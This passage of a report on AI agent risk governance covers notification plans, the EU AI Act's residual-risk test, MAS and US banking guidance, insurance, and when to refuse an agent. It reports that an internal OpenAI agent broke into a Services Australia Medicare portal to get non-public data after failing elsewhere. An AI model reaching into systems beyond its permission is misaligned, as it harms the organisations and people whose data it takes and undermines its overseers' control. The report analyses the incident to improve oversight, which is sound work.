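An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

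| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 1 |
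| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 4 |

News of OpenAI's breach took nine days from the company's email to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, Information Age reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government now plans to create an AI safety regulator in response (ABC News, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*).

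According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its wish for accuracy is understandable, since an early report may be wrong and cause needless alarm. But a company can state what remains uncertain in a preliminary notice, and with such a notice Services Australia could have started securing the portal in August.

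A notification plan would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. That delay required better monitoring. A plan could have removed most of the 29 days before the email and some of the nine that followed. Before approving an agent that can reach outside systems, a company should settle:

- who decides to notify, and who does it if that person is away
- a contact at each organisation the agent could affect, with a phone number that someone answers at night
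- a deadline that starts when staff first have good reason to suspect harm
- what the first notice must contain, even if the cause is still unknown.

An agent can also reach an organisation that nobody put on the list, as OpenAI's did, so the plan needs a default reporting route, such as the national cyber security agency, and a phone call to confirm that someone has read the message.

### The EU's test of acceptable risk

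A manager's acceptance of the remaining risk isn't enough if the law sets its own test. The EU AI Act sets one for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text. It requires that the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then add safeguards for those it can't eliminate. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand.

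The article gives no figure for an acceptable risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, a scholarly analysis of the draft, called the Commission's original approach unworkable and argued for considering reasonableness and weighing costs against benefits. The draft covered "any" residual risk, while the final text covers the "relevant" residual risk and only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. The final text still gives no guidance on how to weigh a remaining risk against a system's benefits, so a provider should record its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

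These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not cover the Act's separate transparency rules.

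Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The invoice agent probably falls outside it, because the agent mainly puts the company's money at risk and does not work in a listed area.

### Financial regulators and insurers

Singapore has some of the most explicit expectations for how banks and other financial firms manage AI risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued them as guidelines on 7 October 2026 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Under the guidelines, boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite and accountabilities. Firms should meet the first group of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028.

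Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines cover AI agents. Firms remain accountable for AI that third parties supply, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank therefore can't transfer the risk of an agent it buys to the vendor simply by signing a contract. MAS will consult on further guidance for agents in 2027. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS is also developing a protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate.

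US bank regulators, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk when they revised it in April 2026. The reason, according to the OCC, which supervises national banks, is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even if the guidance had covered agents, it would not have bound banks, because the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. A US bank therefore has to design its own test of acceptable risk and be ready to defend it.

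The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes 12 practices, which also emphasise the role of the board and senior management. It presents them as a reference and not as an international standard.

Insurance is less certain, because cover depends on the wording of each policy. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth rate alone doesn't show how many claims there were or how many involved agents. The warning about gaps is still a good reason for the finance director to ask the insurer:

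- Does the policy exclude losses caused by AI, or by software acting without a person?
- If a clerk approved the false payment, does the policy treat it as theft or as a payment the company chose to make?
- Does cover depend on a safeguard, such as phoning the supplier?
- How soon must the company report a loss?

If cover does depend on the phone call and a clerk skips it, the company could lose the payment and be unable to claim for it. Until the insurer has answered in writing, the risk statement should show losses as if the company had no cover.

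### When to accept and when to refuse

Clinton's case for accepting some risk rests on the warning that refusal drives employees to unapproved agents. Clinton adds that people go around security because the approved route is slow. This is a plausible argument from someone whose company sells agents, and its strength depends on two quantities that Clinton does not estimate. On expected losses alone, refusal is worse only if:

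chance of secret use × average loss from secret use > average loss from the approved agent

Suppose secret use of an unapproved invoice tool would cost a company $10,000 a year on average, while an approved agent would cost it $4,100 in losses. Refusing to approve the agent would then increase expected losses only if the chance of secret use were above 41%. The company can also limit what an unapproved agent could do. A clerk can paste invoices into a personal chatbot, but the chatbot can't propose payments if the payment system accepts proposals only from approved accounts.

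Management has the strongest case for refusing to accept a risk when nobody can put a limit on the worst outcome. For example, a coding agent might be able to delete a company's production database and every backup. If a single deletion would close the business, an estimate of one in 1,000 years offers little reassurance, especially since it could be wrong by a factor of 100. No yearly saving in staff time would compensate for losing the business. When an agent could expose patients' records, most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

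Clinton would not accept such an agent either, and warns that saying yes without controls leads to incidents. Clinton wants companies to accept risks that they have bounded, so the disagreement is about how far to trust the bound. Anthropic's incident-response agent provides evidence for both sides. Its assessors did not foresee that it would request a code fix, which is a reason to distrust any list of worst outcomes, but the enforced requirement for human review still held.

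Managers should therefore accept a worst case only if someone has tested the limits it depends on. If no such limit exists, they should refuse the permission that makes the loss unbounded, but they may not have to refuse the whole agent. The coding agent could work on a copy of the database, with no credential for the original or its backups. Clinton advises reviewers to look for conditions under which they would approve an agent. If a manager includes those conditions in the refusal, the team that asked for the agent knows what to build next and has less reason to go ahead in secret.
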